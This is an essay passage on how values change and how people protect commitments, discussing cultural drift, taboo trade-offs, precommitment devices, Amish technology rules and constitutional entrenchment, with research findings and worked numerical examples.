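| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One dominant elite culture |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and disease | Mainly differences in birth rates |
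| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | World economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Change from within | People tried to keep the old ways | People admire activists who change them |

Hanson thinks marriage norms and laws improve mainly when whole cultures compete, because nobody can change them alone. He isn't worried about things people can vary on their own, such as how a shopkeeper keeps stock, because others will copy a new method if it works. He supports his claim about cultures with comparisons from biology and business. More of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats such as coral reefs than from those in large ones, and industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. The comparisons are loose because a country can copy a neighbour's divorce law without either country dying out.

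Hanson's main example is falling fertility, which first led him to the subject. He attributes it to about half a dozen cultural trends. In standard economic models, innovation depends on the number of people, so he expects it to stop as populations shrink. Meanwhile, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) double in number about every twenty years. He projects that they could dominate the world within a few centuries, much as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire.

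The projection depends heavily on the rate of growth. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America. After 300 years, there would be about 13 billion if their population doubled every 20 years, but only about 72 million if it doubled every 40. Nobody can say which is more accurate, because that depends on how many children the Amish of the twenty-third century will want and how many of those children will leave the community.

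*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay by Hanson's interviewer, raises similar doubts. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak around 2080, but the essay gives little weight to projections that extend the trend for another century or two. Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson cites, wrote that his results were not a forecast. Universities and research laboratories may also have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson acknowledges that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, though it would not stop cultures from drifting.

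Hanson's claim about a single world culture is also open to question. In the World Values Survey, countries' average answers have spread out since 1981. Hanson could reply that he means elites, whom a survey of ordinary adults mostly misses. Even so, if one culture were absorbing all the others, we would expect national averages to move closer together.

Even if all of Hanson's predictions came true, that would not show that the new values are worse. In the forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a puzzled reader asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies by having more children, selection is working just as Hanson says it should. The losses he fears, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses only to people who value those things.

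Hanson replied under the post that this is why such people should be worried, just as Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He adds in his essay that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes survival a means to other ends, so a "maladaptive" value is not necessarily a bad one. When cable television reached Indian villages, for example, births fell, but so did women's acceptance of wife-beating. The fall in births is a warning sign under Hanson's theory, but the theory gives no reason to regret the change in attitudes to beating.

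Hanson also relies on standards other than survival when he considers remedies. He writes that reviving war, poverty and disease might help restore selection, but would do severe harm. If survival were all that mattered, the suffering would not be a reason against reviving them.

Hanson's argument exposes a weakness in Dewey's. An experiment is useful only if somebody can tell when it has failed, and if every society adopts the same custom at once, there is nothing to compare it with. People who want values to stay open to revision therefore have good reason to protect the variety among societies that Hanson regrets losing, whatever they think about birth rates.

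### Have people learned something true?

Huemer argues that liberalism has spread because it is correct, much as astronomers in Japan and Egypt came to agree about the age of the Earth. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Hanson suspects instead that modern societies are drifting back towards the habits of foragers, including a taste for democracy.

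Huemer considers several rival explanations for the spread of liberal values. Genes change too slowly to explain why Americans turned so quickly against racial segregation. He doubts that safety and wealth make people liberal, because the aristocrats of the past had both and oppressed everyone else. If slavery ended because it suited farms better than factories, then votes for women, the decline of torture and the end of empires would each need a separate explanation, and Huemer finds it hard to believe that all these changes went in the same direction by chance. Morris's theory about energy is one attempt to find a common cause. Huemer also argues that liberal values conflict with the biases one would expect from evolution and culture, such as favouring one's own group.

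Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, proposes a common cause that doesn't involve moral truth. Most people dislike being pushed around and resist when they can. Foragers resisted successfully, and anthropologists have no record of a nomadic band in which one man could give another direct orders. Farming societies were too large for everyone to keep watch on the powerful, and their rulers had armies, so hierarchy returned and lasted until ordinary people regained some influence. On this account, liberalism within societies is partly a return to the equality of forager bands.

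One group's success can then inspire another. In 1780, Bett, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, heard a public reading of the state's constitution, which said that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the men who demanded equality for themselves had not already applied it to people like her, if they had recognised a moral truth.

Self-interest can't explain why people help those who have no power over them, so Cofnas also appeals to empathy, which he thinks evolved because it helped animals care for their relatives and partners. He argues that as governments get better at preventing violence, people see less of it and become more sensitive to it. But violence can fall without any change in values. The American murder rate has dropped by about half since the 1990s, though Americans already disapproved of murder then.

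Cofnas concludes that the spread of liberalism supports neither side of the dispute about moral truth. Liberalism has also spread less uniformly than Huemer suggests. His evidence on slavery and torture covers centuries, but in recent decades countries' views on obedience and homosexuality have diverged. And if MacAskill is right that abolition could easily have failed, the truth about slavery had little influence on people.

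However, a belief that starts in self-interest can still be well founded. Bett wanted to be free for her own sake, but she also knew things about slavery that her owner had reason to ignore. Dewey's method depends on hearing from people like her. Whether or not there are moral truths to discover, a change in values deserves more trust when the people it would harm have been able to object.

### When to wait

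People often have to decide about a change before they can be sure that it is good. Suppose that it is an improvement with probability p. If it is good, delaying it costs D, and if it is bad, adopting it now loses L. Suppose also that waiting would show which it is, in time to avoid the loss. The expected cost of going ahead is then (1 − p)L, and the expected cost of waiting is pD, so waiting is better when

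(1 − p)L > pD.

A school might be 80 percent sure that tracking its pupils' phones would be good, and estimate that it would lose 10 units of benefit by delaying if so. If a company would keep the records permanently, the loss if tracking turned out to be bad, L, might be 100 units. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from going ahead and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from waiting, so the school should wait. If the school could delete the records every night and end the scheme at any time, L might be only 10. The expected loss from going ahead would then fall to 2, and the school should go ahead.

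Being able to undo a change can therefore matter more than being confident about it. If L is 100, the school should wait even if it is 90 percent sure, because the expected loss of 10 is more than the expected gain of 9. If L is 10, it should go ahead even if it is only 60 percent sure, because the expected loss of 4 is less than the expected gain of 6. Lock-in is the extreme case, since nobody could undo it. With L at 10,000, even someone 99 percent sure that a value deserved to be permanent should wait, because the expected loss of 100 is more than the expected gain of 9.9.

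The rule doesn't always favour caution. Anyone who applied it to abolition in 1800 would have had to include every further year of slavery in D, the harm from waiting if the change is an improvement. People who recommended patience usually left out this harm to the slaves. If D was 1,000 and L, the harm from going ahead if the change is not an improvement, was 100, even a person who saw only a 20 percent chance that abolition was an improvement should have gone ahead, because the expected harm was 80 from abolition and 200 from waiting.

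Waiting is also less useful if people learn little from it. If a delay had only a 30 percent chance of exposing a bad scheme, the school would avoid only 6 of the expected loss of 20, less than the 8 it would lose by waiting. The school might learn more from a short trial with one class, provided it could delete the records afterwards.

But a trial can change the people who have to judge it, as a month with the recording glasses might change Hanna. So the school should decide beforehand what would count as failure, and also ask the classes it didn't track for their views.

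## Which commitments can people reasonably refuse to trade?

If the head teacher asks one mother at the school how much benefit would make up for tracking her son, she might answer that no amount would, and that he shouldn't have asked. She would be treating her son's privacy as a protected value, one that its holder says nobody should trade for any amount of another good. Many people talk this way about votes, forests or human lives. Some of them have good reasons, but the refusal isn't itself a reason.

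### What people say they would never sell

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked students from American campus political groups to judge fourteen transactions. Five were ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services. The other nine were for things Americans generally couldn't buy legally, including votes, organs for transplant, the right to a jury trial, adoption rights for orphans, and someone to serve one's prison sentence. The students rated how angry each deal made them and what they thought of anyone who would allow it. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the forbidden deals averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. Libertarians hardly minded either kind, while socialists disliked even some of the ordinary purchases.

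The students also rated how willing they were to campaign against an invented proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals averaged 4.35 out of 7 if they answered before reading the list of deals and 5.68 if they answered afterwards, and conservatives showed a similar rise. Tetlock and colleagues think merely considering such deals made the students feel tainted, so they wanted to reaffirm their values. The researchers acknowledge that the list may instead have made the threat seem more real.

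In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or on other needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Readers were angrier if he chose the other needs. But even when he saved Johnny, their outrage averaged 3.43 if he decided after long thought, compared with 1.51 if he decided at once. In a version with one liver and two dying boys, they thought better of Robert if he took his time.

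Most of us would think less of a friend who needed a week to decide whether to betray us. Hesitation is a worse way to judge someone who runs a hospital, because spending on equipment and good doctors also saves children, even if we can't name them.

People can also hold terrible things sacred, so calling a value sacred doesn't make it a good one. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes a small experiment with supporters of a group linked to Al Qaeda, who rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. After hearing that their peers were less willing, they lowered their own ratings for both sacred and non-sacred values.

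### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that refusals of this kind come from rules about what a person may do rather than concern about how much harm results. That would explain why people who want to protect forests at any price often say that destroying a small one is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference. In one of Baron and Spranca's experiments, participants said what they would pay for a chance of saving an endangered species. Those who regarded species as protected gave less weight than others to the likelihood of success, but they still gave it some weight.

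In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold these rules. Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes sewn by children. On average, the students called 57 percent of the acts unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. She then asked them to think of benefits that would justify those acts. They could do so about half the time, but changed their answer in only about one case in ten.

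Lowering the risk had a larger effect. In an online experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, for instance by making a wild plant extinct. Even in cases where people had said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, they approved it 43 percent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it about 8 percent of the time. Baron and Leshner suggest that when people call a value absolute, they have in mind a violation of a certain size and likelihood.

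These were small experiments on imaginary choices, and researchers disagree on some points. Baron and his colleagues found that protected values make people especially reluctant to do harm, as opposed to letting it happen. A later paper, also called *Protected Values*, reports that people linked such values more often to duties to act than to prohibitions.

More recent studies used larger samples. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (2025), Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues asked 708 Dutch adults to choose between health insurance policies that differed in their premiums and in how many patients would die because they lacked cover. The choices fitted a model in which trading lives for lower premiums carries a fixed penalty, as if people would pay about €20 a month to avoid the trade. The penalty varied widely between groups of respondents. In a similar experiment on organ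 transplants, with 691 people, the penalty made no significant difference overall. These results suggest that the taboo makes people more reluctant to trade lives for money, rather than unwilling to do so at any price.

### Infinite weight

It is fortunate that few people mean "at any price" literally. Suppose that Hanna values her life at $10 million when she weighs small risks. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying then costs her

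1/1,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $0.01,

so she would pay a cent to remove it. If she gave her life infinite weight, the same risk would cost her infinitely much, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. She ought to spend everything she owns to remove it, and she would then have nothing left for the next one-in-a-billion risk. The sum couldn't even help her choose between dangers, because crossing a quiet street and walking along a motorway would both come out as infinitely bad.

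She could avoid the infinities by giving her life absolute priority. She would then compare her options by risk alone and consider other things only to break a tie. But two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so her work, her friends and her privacy would almost never affect what she did. If one way home were a billionth more dangerous than another, she would have to take the safer one, even if it took an hour longer.

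She also couldn't give absolute priority to two goods, such as her own life and her child's, because sooner or later she would have to risk one for the other. People seem to accept this when goods conflict. Baron and Leshner asked participants which of two government programmes to cut, such as famine relief or cancer surgery for the poor. Some pairs were made up of programmes that participants had just called unacceptable to cut. In about two-thirds of those conflicts, they saw nothing immoral in cutting one programme to spare the other.

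Hanna also can't ignore every risk below one in a million. If she took a thousand such risks, her chance of dying would be about one in a thousand. To ignore small risks safely, she would have to consider how many she takes.

### Rules about acts, and their limits

A rule about acts avoids these problems. Someone can refuse all her life to sell her vote, because the rule doesn't require her to spend her savings stopping everyone else from selling theirs. She can also refuse to betray a friend or torture a prisoner, since keeping one of these rules doesn't stop her from keeping the others. But the rule has to cover what she knowingly does, not everything that might follow from it. A surgeon can refuse ever to kill a patient for his organs, but she could never operate if she refused to do anything that might kill a patient.

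Such rules look odd to anyone who cares only about results. If selling votes is bad, perhaps a voter should sell hers if the money would stop a hundred others from selling theirs. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to refuse such offers. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, a more zealous man will take it. By a simple count of consequences, he should accept. Williams objected that this treats George's convictions as one more item in the sum, when he has built his life around them. If he dropped them whenever other people's plans changed the total, he would lose his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

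Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he denied that this was obvious.

A rule may therefore need a threshold, a level of harm above which it no longer applies. Hanna might resolve never to share her location for convenience, but to share it at once if her child went missing. Even if sharing it saved her four minutes every working day, or about 15 hours a year, she could refuse, because her exception is only for preventing serious harm.

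Critics find thresholds arbitrary. If Jim may shoot one villager to save nineteen, they ask, may he do it to save three? Nobody can give the exact number, but some cases are still clear. People can't say exactly how much snow should close a school, but they know it should open when there is none. A more practical worry is that someone under pressure will persuade herself that she has reached the threshold when she hasn't.

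### What a price does

Some refusals protect a good that a sale would destroy. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that many people would be indignant at being offered money to leave their spouse for a month, though they might take a well-paid job that kept them away for just as long. He argued that refusing to compare friendship with money is part of being a friend. If a man would drop his friend for $50,000, the friendship can last only until someone offers him that much. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, similarly note that people find it offensive, not just difficult, to put a monetary value on their children or friendships.

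Raz doesn't claim that friendship is worth more than any sum of money. People often neglect their friends to earn money, and on his view this may make them worse friends without making them irrational. But the argument seems too strong for desperate cases. A woman who gave up a friend because it was the only way to pay for her daughter's operation might have been a true friend until then.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different reason for turning down good offers, which is that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something slightly better. He had used the same eraser since he began lecturing and didn't want a new one. By the same reasoning, a museum shouldn't scrape off a good painting to reuse the canvas for a slightly better one.

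Cohen's conservatism differs from the bias that Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to expose, though the two may look alike. The test is about amounts, while Cohen was concerned with particular things. A father who wouldn't exchange his daughter for a slightly cleverer girl isn't misjudging how much cleverness is best. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can justify losing something valuable. He also didn't extend his conservatism to injustice, so it offers no defence of an old institution like slavery.

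A price can also weaken an obligation when nobody intends it to. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of counting latecomers, six of the centres introduced a fine and the other four did not. Over the next twelve weeks, more parents came late at the centres with fines, and lateness didn't fall again after the fines ended. Parents who had once felt bad about keeping a teacher late could now think of the extra time as something they had bought.

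The researchers counted latecomers and didn't measure guilt, so the study doesn't confirm that interpretation, though it is the usual one. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that penalties can change what people know. Parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late, and they would have remembered this after the fine ended. In that case, they could have cared about the teachers as much as before.

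Penalties don't affect everyone in the same way, either. *Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which participants could take money and sometimes had to pay a penalty for it. Some took more when there was a penalty, and others stopped taking any. A fee paid beforehand reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same size paid afterwards made no significant difference overall. So anyone who opposes pricing something because a price would spoil it should have evidence that it would.

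### Grounds for refusing

The argument against selling a friendship also applies to an honest verdict or a sincere apology, because nobody can buy one and still get what they wanted. The argument rules out selling these things, but not giving them up for other reasons.

People can reasonably refuse to trade away what they need to judge later changes. Suppose a company offers a town free housing if the residents agree never to read criticism of the company. The residents may benefit for years, but if the houses are unsafe, they have given up their best chance of finding out. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it.

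People can also reasonably refuse to trade what belongs to someone else. The students who gave away their friends' email addresses for a pizza were trading something that wasn't theirs. Hanna can't agree on behalf of the strangers her recording glasses would film, whatever the shop offers her. This reason for refusing no longer applies if those people consent.

A permanent loss calls for more caution, as it does under the waiting rule, but it seldom justifies refusing every possible offer. Refusing can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient who needed a kidney.

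A rule against trading something away is sometimes reasonable because many small trades can add up to a large loss. If Hanna gives up 2 percent of her remaining privacy each time a service offers her something useful, she will have about 36 percent left after fifty trades (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), even though each loss will have seemed small.

Breaking a commitment once may also make it easier to break again. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, asked some participants whether to feed 100 families without touching the rainforest or to clear an acre and feed 500, and 46 percent chose to clear the acre. For other participants, feeding 100 families already meant clearing one acre, and feeding 500 meant clearing two. The second option still fed 400 more families for one more acre, but 78 percent chose it. Berman and Kupor think that once people can't keep a principle,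 they want the violation to be worth it.

Each participant made a single decision, so the experiment doesn't show anyone's principles weakening over time. Since anyone can predict a slippery slope, a person who refuses for this reason should be able to describe the next few steps and explain why people would take them.

### Five candidates

A vote meets most of these conditions. It is supposed to express the voter's own judgment, and selling it replaces that judgment with the buyer's. Other voters have a claim to an election that nobody has bought, and they rely on elections to reverse policies that turn out badly. So a voter can reasonably refuse any sum of money for her vote, even though the money might be useful and selling one vote would hardly ever change an election. But perhaps she could not reasonably refuse a kidnapper who demands her vote as ransom.

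People have an even stronger reason to refuse to trade freedom of thought, because without it they may not notice what else they have lost. They should keep the ability to inquire and object, but that doesn't require every sentence to be publishable. For example, a wartime ban on printing the positions of ships is narrow, can end with the war, and still lets people argue about whether it is necessary.

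Selling kidneys is a harder case. Econlib, an economics website, reports that nine in ten people in Tetlock's surveys opposed organ markets. But Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that people become more willing to sell their own organs if they hear that it is the only way to prevent deaths. A person can refuse to sell a kidney at any price without owing anyone a reason, but a ban on all sales needs one because patients die waiting for transplants. Defenders of a ban say that payment would spoil a gift, and Smeele and colleagues cite evidence that offers of money make people less willing to donate. If that holds generally, a market might save few lives. But a total ban would be much harder to defend if a careful trial showed that paying donors saved many lives without exploiting the poor.

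Hanna's location falls in between. Sharing it for a day destroys nothing, and she can stop tomorrow. But the company may keep the records for good, the records also show whom she visits, and privacy is easy to lose in small steps. She could reasonably refuse any service that kept or sold her records, however much time it saved her, though these grounds don't oblige her to refuse. She could also reasonably use one that deleted them every night.

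Refusing any trade-off over the engineered wheat in Baron and Leshner's experiment is unreasonable, at least in the mildest cases. In these, the only possible harm was a stomach ache for one in every million people who ate the wheat. Yet 11 percent of responses held that no benefit could justify that harm, and in a third of these cases the benefit was halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. A stomach ache is temporary, and people who accept the risk of one can still change their minds later. The hungry children have a claim, as do the people who might get a stomach ache. Someone who finds engineered crops repugnant can decline to eat them, but her repugnance gives her no reason to keep them from everyone else. She would have a better case if the wheat risked the extinction of several species, because that loss would be permanent.

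### When the refusal is a mistake

People have sometimes opposed useful changes by declaring something sacred. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a common example. Before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, critics called the method unnatural and warned that it would turn children into manufactured goods. Millions of IVF children have been born since. If the critics had prevailed, many couples would have grown too old to have children while they waited.

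The warning about manufactured goods was a prediction that in vitro fertilization would make parents treat their children worse, and people could check it by watching how parents behaved. Other critics had better grounds. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1971 that doctors would be risking serious, possibly lifelong harm to children who couldn't agree to the experiment. But if the lack of consent were decisive, it would rule out ordinary conception as well. The remaining question was how large the risk was, and animal studies and the first births could help to answer it. A critic who had objected only on grounds of safety should have been ready to change her mind if that evidence was reassuring.

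Some opponents of IVF object that clinics discard embryos, which they believe have the same moral claims as children. They would object no matter how many healthy babies IVF produced. They can reasonably refuse it for themselves, but most people who want to use it don't share their view of embryos. The opponents may reply that abolitionists didn't wait for slaveholders to agree with them. That reply is fair if they are right about embryos, so the dispute depends on what an embryo is, and calling it sacred doesn't settle that question.

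Refusing a trade does more harm when people also refuse to discuss it, as when Tetlock's readers blamed Robert for thinking before he saved Johnny. If scientists had been too ashamed to consider IVF, nobody would have learned whether the fears about it were justified. But people can refuse a trade and still discuss it. The mother at the school could hear what the tracking is for and tell the head teacher which of her reasons he would have to answer, without letting him track her son in the meantime.

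## How do people keep a commitment when dropping it is easier?

The mother at the school may have good reasons for not letting the head teacher track her son through an app. She will need those reasons again next term, when the other parents have agreed to the tracking and the app has become the easiest way to hear about a cancelled bus.

Suppose Hanna returns to her old standard and resolves not to share her location with the transit app. She doesn't mind the company having one day's record, but she doesn't want it to work out her routine, which takes ten days of records. On Monday, sharing would save her four minutes and reveal nothing important, so she makes an exception and plans to refuse from Tuesday. On Tuesday she faces the same choice and makes another exception. By the second Friday she has saved 40 minutes and the company knows her routine. If someone had offered her that trade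 all at once, she would have turned it down.

Hanna was right each morning that one more day hardly mattered. But she wrongly assumed that she would refuse the next day, when she would have the same reasons to share. If she had been counting, she could have stopped after nine days, but most losses have no such clear cutoff. Present bias makes refusing even harder, because she gets the four minutes immediately.

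She could make one decision for all the mornings and resolve not to reconsider it. But as Liberman pointed out about smokers, whatever tempts people to break a resolution also tempts them to reconsider it.

### Tied to the mast

People who distrust their later judgment can use precommitment, which means acting now to make it harder or impossible to choose otherwise later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment. In *Ulysses Revisited*, he observes that people usually want more options but are sometimes better off with fewer.

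Ulysses used ropes, but people can also bind themselves by giving up information. According to Seneca, Julius Caesar found letters written to his defeated rival Pompey and burned them so that he couldn't be angry about their contents.

A milder method is to make people lose money if they give in. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested this in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. On the Philippine island of Mindanao, a bank offered 781 smokers a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Customers then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 83 of the smokers (11 percent) signed up. On average they put in about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on six months of cigarettes.

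The trial also shows that resolve alone often fails. More than half of the 616 smokers in a comparison group, who received only information and tips on quitting, had expected to quit within six months. A year later, only about 9 to 15 percent passed a surprise test, depending on how the researchers counted people who didn't take it. Smokers who had received the bank's offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass, although by then nobody had any money at stake. Giving another group pictures of blackened lungs and similar warnings to carry around made no significant difference.

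However, the contract itself may not explain most of this improvement. In the largest round of the trial, 9 of the 49 people who signed passed the surprise test, counting anyone who didn't take it as a smoker. So did about 50 of the 466 who had turned the contract down. At the comparison group's rate, about 4 and 40 would have passed, so roughly two-thirds of the extra quitters had never signed. Giné and colleagues suggest that merely knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible or desirable. The gap in that round was also small enough to be chance. (Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online.)

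About two-thirds of the people who signed failed to quit, losing about 280 pesos on average. Few people want a commitment device this strict, but when Allcott and colleagues offered people daily phone limits, most used them.

A precommitment can also bind people when they have good reason to break it. Ulysses's crew, with wax in their ears, couldn't have heard him warn them about a rock. A password that only Hanna's brother knows could likewise lock her out when she needs access. A deposit is safer because she can always break her promise and lose the money, but that also makes the promise easier to break.

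### The telephone outside the house

Hanna's friends would still plan their evenings around the app if she alone bound herself. A community can change what its members expect of one another, as the Old Order Amish have tried to do for more than a century. The Old Order Amish are Christians in North America who dress plainly and don't own cars. They live in church districts, usually of a few dozen families, and each district has its own bishop and rules.

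An Amish district often begins to consider a device when a member starts using one. Members also watch how new technology affects their non-Amish neighbours, so they can see its effects without using it themselves. The leaders may allow a trial while people discuss the device, sometimes for years. Beliefnet describes a trial of mobile phones that had already lasted ten years. People ask whether the device will strengthen or weaken the family and the church, and whether members will still visit one another and need one another's help. Beliefnet says that the bishops usually make the final decision, while other accounts describe a vote. In many districts, the leaders propose a rule and ask the members to affirm it before communion. They may postpone communion if people can't agree.

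Telephone lines reached some Amish farms around 1910. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account of what followed. Two women were gossiping about a third, who had picked up her receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some members gave up their telephones, but others refused, and a splinter group formed, partly over this issue.

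Amish families still needed to call doctors and do business, so many districts eventually allowed a telephone outside the home, often in a small shack that several families share. Amish America's *Not An Outhouse* compares the arrangement to an old party line combined with an answering machine. Callers leave a message, and someone checks the messages and calls back later. Families can call a doctor when they need one, but incoming calls don't interrupt supper, and few people would chat for long in an unheated shack in winter.

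The Amish moved the telephone out of the house, which kept most of its benefits, avoided much of the harm, and made each call slightly inconvenient. An Amish farmer who feels like chatting has to go outside first, whereas Hanna needs willpower to refuse the app every morning.

New devices can undermine this arrangement. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes the "black-box phone", a landline phone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network. It works as a mobile phone when plugged into a car's cigarette lighter. An Amish business owner told the researcher that his settlement was arguing about it. Someone who uses one could say he has kept to landlines, much as a surgeon in 1970 could say he took organs only from the dead.

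AI raises a similar problem, because a ban on one kind of device doesn't cover a service that people can reach from another. Ethics Alarms (2026), a blog, quotes a report on an Old Order congregation that bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and religiously filtered internet access. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, an Amish man whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT from his flip phone to research an excavating machine. Few Amish seem to use AI so far. A local expert's estimates imply that at most about 2,000 of the roughly 40,000 Amish people in the settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, have tried generative AI.

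The Amish judge each machine by its effects and don't object to modern machines as such, so it isn't inconsistent for them to accept AI while rejecting cars and mains electricity, although Ethics Alarms says it is. A car makes it easy for members to live and work far apart, while asking AI about an excavator changes little at home. However, Harrison Dupré reports in *Amish Romance* that Daniel Wengerd, a minister in the congregation, used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note, which is harder to separate from family life.

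Much of the burden falls on members who disagree with a ruling. They can argue, obey or leave, and a baptised adult who leaves may be unable to eat at the same table as her parents. The rules also make businesses lose customers and delay calls for help in an emergency. But districts can correct their mistakes. Some bishops now allow telephones in workplaces, and a family that dislikes one district's rules can sometimes move to another.

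### Clauses that no majority may change

In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote had the two-thirds majority needed for a constitutional change, though the Nazis had kept all the Communist deputies away and armed men filled the building. The people who drafted the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, wanted to put some principles beyond the reach of any majority. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. It also protects the division of the country into federal states.

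Judges still have to decide what the protected words mean. In 1968 parliament amended the constitution to let the authorities tap telephones in some security cases without ever telling the people tapped, and to replace court review with review by a body it appointed. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, though three of the eight judges thought it violated Article 79(3). The clause had not changed, but the court's interpretation allowed surveillance that a German in 1949 might have thought dignity ruled out.

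A clause of this kind can also protect an injustice. The original American Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress attempted lock-in by approving an amendment that would have permanently prevented later amendments from giving it power over slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it.

The philosopher Spinoza admired the ancient Persians for having laws that even their kings couldn't repeal. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the passage, in which Spinoza cites the biblical Book of Daniel. But the story in Daniel shows a danger of such laws. Jealous officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree designed to trap Daniel. The king then spends the day trying to save him from the lions but can't change his own law.

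In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now. He answers that some constitutional limits increase what later generations can do. If a majority could cancel the next election, the voters after it would have no say. This justifies protecting elections and free debate, which people need to judge later changes, but it doesn't justify protecting the slave trade.

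Elster had compared a society that adopts a constitution to Ulysses at the mast, but he came to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding, because a society isn't one large person. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people only try to bind others. The Americans who protected the slave trade until 1808 fit this description, since their promise harmed enslaved people, who had no vote on it. The Basic Law is a milder case. State parliaments approved it without a referendum, and most Germans alive today were born later. They may still be glad to have Article 79(3), but its defenders can't say that today's Germans bound themselves, so they have to show that it protects something worth protecting.

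### No accounts before sixteen

Australia used an ordinary law, which parliament can repeal. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. One argument for such a law is that it could free children from a collective trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

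eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator's first evaluation, compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15, and from their parents, before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

| Answer | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
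| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent didn't know the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's beliefs about one another changed more than their use did. If this continues, fewer children might stay online for fear of missing out. But children may soon notice that their classmates are still online. The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change is due to the law. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or in what they did offline.

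Half of the children who kept an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Others had given a false age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports similar results from an independent study of 408 adolescents. More than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake accounts or accounts belonging to friends or family.

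Meta says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). We can learn little from this total about how many children have stopped using social media, because a child can have several accounts and open another when one is removed.

The Australian government has since tried to put more pressure on the platforms. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a June bill to raise the maximum fine to A$99 million. *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue four companies. These measures target the right party if children still have accounts mainly because platforms fail to check ages.

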